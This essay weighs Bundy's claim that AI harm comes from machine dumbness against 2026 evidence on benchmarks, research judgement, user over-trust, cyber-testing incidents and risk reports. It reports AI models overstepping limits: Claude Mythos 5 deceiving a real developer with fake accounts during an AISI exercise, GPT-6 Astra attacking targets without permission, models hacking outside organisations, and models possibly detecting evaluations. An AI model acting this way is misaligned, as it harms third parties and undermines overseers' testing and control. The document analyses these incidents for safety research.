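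Other general models have moved into specialist fields. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. According to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), about 11 percent of the designs bound.

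Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8 percent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about IQ tests also applies to this exam. The devices and the formal proof are better evidence of breadth because they are finished pieces of work of very different kinds.

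The leading models are no longer narrow AI. But Bundy's definition of AGI is very demanding, because it requires a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Mollick had asked it to hack some hardware, start a profitable business, reconstruct a famously hard humanities course and do original academic research.

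### One number for many abilities

The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An Epoch analysis published in September 2026 found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At first sight, the index looks like the ladder that Bundy said did not exist.

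Anyone can combine scores into a single number, so the existence of the index proves little. But if models that are better at mathematics are usually better at programming and science too, that number loses fairly little information about them. This pattern would be evidence for the sort of correlation Chalmers needs, and against Bundy's picture of skills that advance separately.

But the correlation would hold only among the models and tests in the index. The leading models learn in similar ways from similar material, which may be why their abilities rise together. The index may also miss abilities that are hard to score. The linear model of intelligence would require ranking a chess computer, a crow and a person, which the index does not do. Epoch found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the two models were roughly level on the index, but they could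 have reached similar totals with different strengths.

### A test of research judgement

AI models' ability to judge research proposals seems to lag well behind their other abilities. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. Three months later, Sarah Wang ran newer models on the same test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

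With only 92 pairs, luck alone would often move a guesser's score by five points either way, so a score slightly below chance need not mean that a model's judgement is worse than guessing. The gap between 60 and 77 percent is harder to attribute to luck. The test covers only one field, and the human figure shows that experts disagree among themselves, so it would be rash to conclude that models lack judgement in general. Still, if judgement improved along with models' other abilities, one would expect the newer models to score higher, and they showed no sign of doing so.

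Poor judgement about which research to pursue matters more than an inability to count the legs on a cartoon animal. Choosing research is part of designing better machines, so this weakness could slow Good's loop even if the machines program very well. Bundy's claim that some dumbness will remain looks right so far.

### Who runs the coalition

Bundy expected a zoo of specialised machines, which people would assemble into coalitions. Fable 5.2 has already done much of the assembling itself. 余 (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, on the Chinese news site Huxiu, that an Anthropic engineer asked the model to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, it coordinated more than a thousand subagents, AI workers that each do part of a job. They wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days without a break. The system starts up on a laptop and has its own kernel, drivers,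 file storage, windows and installer.

In this project the model did the orchestrating that Bundy had reserved for people. Testing and reviewing also did some of the work of noticing when a task is beyond a system's abilities, since an agent that checks code can catch another agent's failure. Software is a favourable case, however, because it is quickly obvious when a program doesn't start. If a coalition ran a hospital ward, a bad decision might go undetected for months.

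Bundy's zoo of narrow systems has not disappeared either. In OpenAI's protein work, specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. A general model that calls on specialised ones can do some of the integrating that Bundy found missing from the "Big Switch". Narrow systems may therefore survive as its tools, forming a kind of zoo that people no longer have to coordinate themselves.

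### What would settle it

The dispute over whether AI systems stay narrow in the strict sense is over, but it is still unclear whether general systems will keep weaknesses that leave people in charge of the important work. A larger version of the TASTE test would help answer this. With about 600 pairs instead of 92, the margin of chance in a guesser's score would shrink from five points to two. If models that nobody had trained for the test reached the human score as their general abilities grew, a persistent weakness would have disappeared. If their scores stayed flat over several generations while the Epoch index kept climbing, Bundy would have good evidence that AI systems can improve in general while staying weak at something important.

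Testing the coalition forecast requires a different experiment. Researchers could give teams of agents long projects in fields where mistakes are slow to appear, and have people supervise half of the teams. The forecast would fail if supervision did not affect the results, even in the unusual cases Bundy reserved for people. It would gain support if the unsupervised teams kept failing in ways the model in charge did not detect.

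## Whether harm comes from incompetent or capable machines

Deep Blue's limits were easy to state. A language model will attempt almost any task, and its weaknesses are mixed in with its strengths, so users find it harder to know when to stop trusting it. Bundy's worry about over-trust therefore still applies to general models, and they may have made the problem worse.

### Guessing what a model can do

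Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form a general opinion of a machine from one answer. In an online survey, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as arithmetic, law and moral reasoning.

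For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a machine's answer to one did not change people's confidence in its answer to the other. According to a statistical model that the researchers trained on the survey, a right answer about a television sitcom barely raises people's confidence in a machine's arithmetic. Wrong answers also change people's confidence more than right ones do. These results count against the crude version of Bundy's claim, that a machine's win at Go makes people expect it to be competent at everything. But the respondents judged an unnamed model by a single answer, while Bundy had in mind machines whose victories made headlines.

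People also misjudged what a model could do when the tasks were more alike. Respondents who saw Meta's Llama-2 model work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed at a nearly identical one. In a person, these abilities would go together.

Misjudging what a model can do can make a better model perform worse in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who has tried both might rightly give A only arithmetic, but wrongly decide that B is good at all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. A then gets everything right, while B gets a third of its questions wrong.

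To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and his co-authors compared people's estimated confidence with the actual answers of eight of them. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the person's confidence, from 0 to 1. Each prediction then earns:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The first term rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. The weight α sets how much more the second matters. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, it is worth using when p ≥ α(1 − p), or equivalently p ≥ α/(1 + α). The user therefore needs the model to be right at least half the time when α is 1, and at least 99 percent of the time when α is 99, which is closer to what a patient would want.

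At the 50 percent threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, with 0.569 out of 1, and Alpaca, a small model, scored lowest, with 0.466. At 99 percent, Alpaca scored highest, with 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence.

The reversal is small, and it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on confidence that the statistical model estimated. The level of the scores matters more than their order. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, and the figures imply an average confidence of a little over 60 percent in the wrong answers of all eight models. People apparently had trouble spotting the errors of both weak and strong models.

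All of these models are now obsolete, and users have had time to learn. Repeating the survey with a current model, under its own name, would show whether they have. Testing Bundy's medical example would require a trial in which doctors use a diagnostic system on a mixture of cases, some outside the range its makers had tested. If he is right, the doctors would accept wrong advice more often outside that range, especially after watching the system succeed inside it. To test the remedy he proposed, the trial could also give half of the doctors a system that warns them when a case is beyond its abilities.

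### One failure, two readings

Bundy's broader claim is that failures come from dumbness. A case from 2026 shows how hard it is to say whether a failure did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

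This looks like a misspecified goal. The testers wanted the data, but they also wanted the model to leave everyone outside the simulation alone, and the goal it pursued left that out.

Bundy could call the machine dumb, because any human contestant would have understood that deceiving a stranger was not part of the exercise. He could add that a machine that misses something so obvious has a serious gap in its intelligence, however well it writes code. Someone on Bostrom's side would answer that the machine was too good at the exercise, since a weaker one would not have thought of the plan or could not have carried it out.

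Both readings fit all nine runs, but Bundy and Bostrom would expect different things from a more capable model. Bundy would expect it to understand what the testers meant and stay inside the simulation, while Bostrom would expect that it might, like the paperclip machine, understand and carry on anyway. "More capable" here means better both at working out what people want and at getting things done. Greater capability would fix the failure only if the machine's understanding of what people want controls what it does.

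The evidence so far is mixed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on similar exercises in which language models simulated all of the surroundings, so nobody could get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission at a higher rate than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, the opposite of what one would expect if greater capability prevented harm. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the comparison shows what the models attempt rather than what a customer's copy would manage to do.

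However, Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why. One explanation is improved training, which would mean that people fixed the problem by working on it and that greater capability alone did not. The other is that the newer models could detect that they were being evaluated. That would not prove they had bad goals, but it would make their good behaviour in tests poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere, which was Bostrom's point about track records.

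Four other incidents fit Bundy's argument better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Somebody had misconfigured the set-up, so the models had real internet access and got into the systems of outside organisations. A machine that was better at noticing its surroundings might have stopped, although one that was worse at hacking would have done less damage. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, which suggests that such accidents are rare, but Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

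Researchers could separate the two readings by asking a model, in a different conversation, whether the testers would approve of a given action. If it reliably answers no but takes the action during the exercise, misunderstanding doesn't explain the violation. They would need to repeat this with increasingly capable models whose training was otherwise similar, in exercises that the models couldn't tell from real work. If Bundy is right, violations should fall as the answers improve, whereas on Bostrom's view they can continue despite the better answers. The main difficulty is building an exercise that a very capable model doesn't recognise as one.

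### Machines that do what they are told

In the cases above, a machine did something its testers did not want. A capable machine can also be dangerous when it does exactly what it is told by someone who means harm.

In December 2026 AISI published a test of whether models could break into a realistic company network by themselves. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. She gives these results for the three OpenAI models:

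| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models because their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave them a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company's network. A fairer test would turn on the safeguards, correct the mistake and add defenders who respond to attacks.

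Still, this danger comes from the models' competence. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, and a criminal would want them because they do this well. The head of the institute, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Bundy had learned from several decades of AI to expect forecasts to overestimate progress, but in this case the people who built the test underestimated it.

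A successful break-in is far from a threat to humanity, and Bundy has some support on that point. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its own models, and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low as of July 2026. This was their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or to training in good behaviour, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

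Their review was fairly light, since it drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could veto it, though Anthropic removed nothing. But the review's conclusion is close to Bundy's in 2017, that existing machines are not about to wipe anyone out.

METR's reviewers thought that these machines were not a catastrophic threat because they were not yet capable enough. That reason is awkward for Bundy, who claims in his title that smart machines are not a threat, because it leaves open what happens when they become capable enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 in 100 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and a 1 in 10 chance, if able, of trying to cause one and getting past the safeguards. The risk is then 1 in 1,000. If the next model is certainly able, the risk rises to 1 in 10, even though its goals and the safeguards are no worse.

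Anthropic's own argument has the same weak point. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do damage unnoticed. Among the argument's limitations, the company lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. Results on AISI's network show how sudden such a change can be, since one OpenAI model never succeeded there and a later one succeeded in every completed run. However, hacking is only one of the abilities a catastrophe would require, and these models came from a different company.

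The limits may already be loosening. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, the ability that Good's intelligence explosion depends on.

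In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These opinions are compatible if the methods that work on today's models might fail on more capable ones. The real test will come when reviewers assess a model that is clearly able to do catastrophic damage. Capability will look much less dangerous than Bostrom feared if they can still rate the risk as low and point to safeguards and training they have checked themselves, but Bundy's argument will no longer be reassuring if they can only say that the model is probably well behaved.

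### The distraction claim

Bundy's last claim is that the focus on superhuman intelligence "is obscuring this very real threat from sub-human intelligence". Others have since made the same complaint. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the journal's editors called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive.

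The usual reply is that nobody has to choose between addressing harm from incompetent machines and harm from capable ones. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, see "a false appearance of scarcity" in the debate and argue that work on safe machines also helps with present problems. This is plausible for some of the technical work. Mythos 5's deception of the developer was a present harm, and researchers also study it for what it might reveal about later machines. The argument is less plausible for research budgets and parliamentary time, which are limited.

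Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then answered some or all of three questions: how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

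The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the June experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

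One result weakly supports Bundy's view. In the May experiment, people who had read the headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger June experiment found a small, statistically insignificant rise instead. A real effect in May therefore seems unlikely, though half of the May sample was British and the June sample was entirely American.

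*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates this study's findings by treating them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said after reading five headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. The control group had also been living with that coverage.

They also did not test Bundy's version of the claim. Their study covered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, while Bundy worried that people trust machines too much. Headlines about AI ending the world might make that worse by leading readers to think that current systems are cleverer than they are. Researchers could easily check this by showing people these headlines and then, using the method of Vafa and his co-authors, asking which questions they would trust a model to answer.

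It is also unclear how much public attention the existential warnings attract. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed. If they are right, though, fear of superintelligence is unlikely to have crowded out the public's other worries.

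Concern about extinction could still have crowded out attention to present harms in foundations and legislatures, where fewer people decide. A survey of the public cannot show what a foundation would otherwise have funded or which bill a legislature would otherwise have passed, so researchers would have to track grants and legislation. They could look at what changed after May 2023, when leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If grants, hearings and bills on present harms then fell in the countries and foundations that took up the statement, but not in similar ones that ignored it, that would be evidence for Bundy's distraction claim. If they held steady or grew, that would be evidence against the claim there too.
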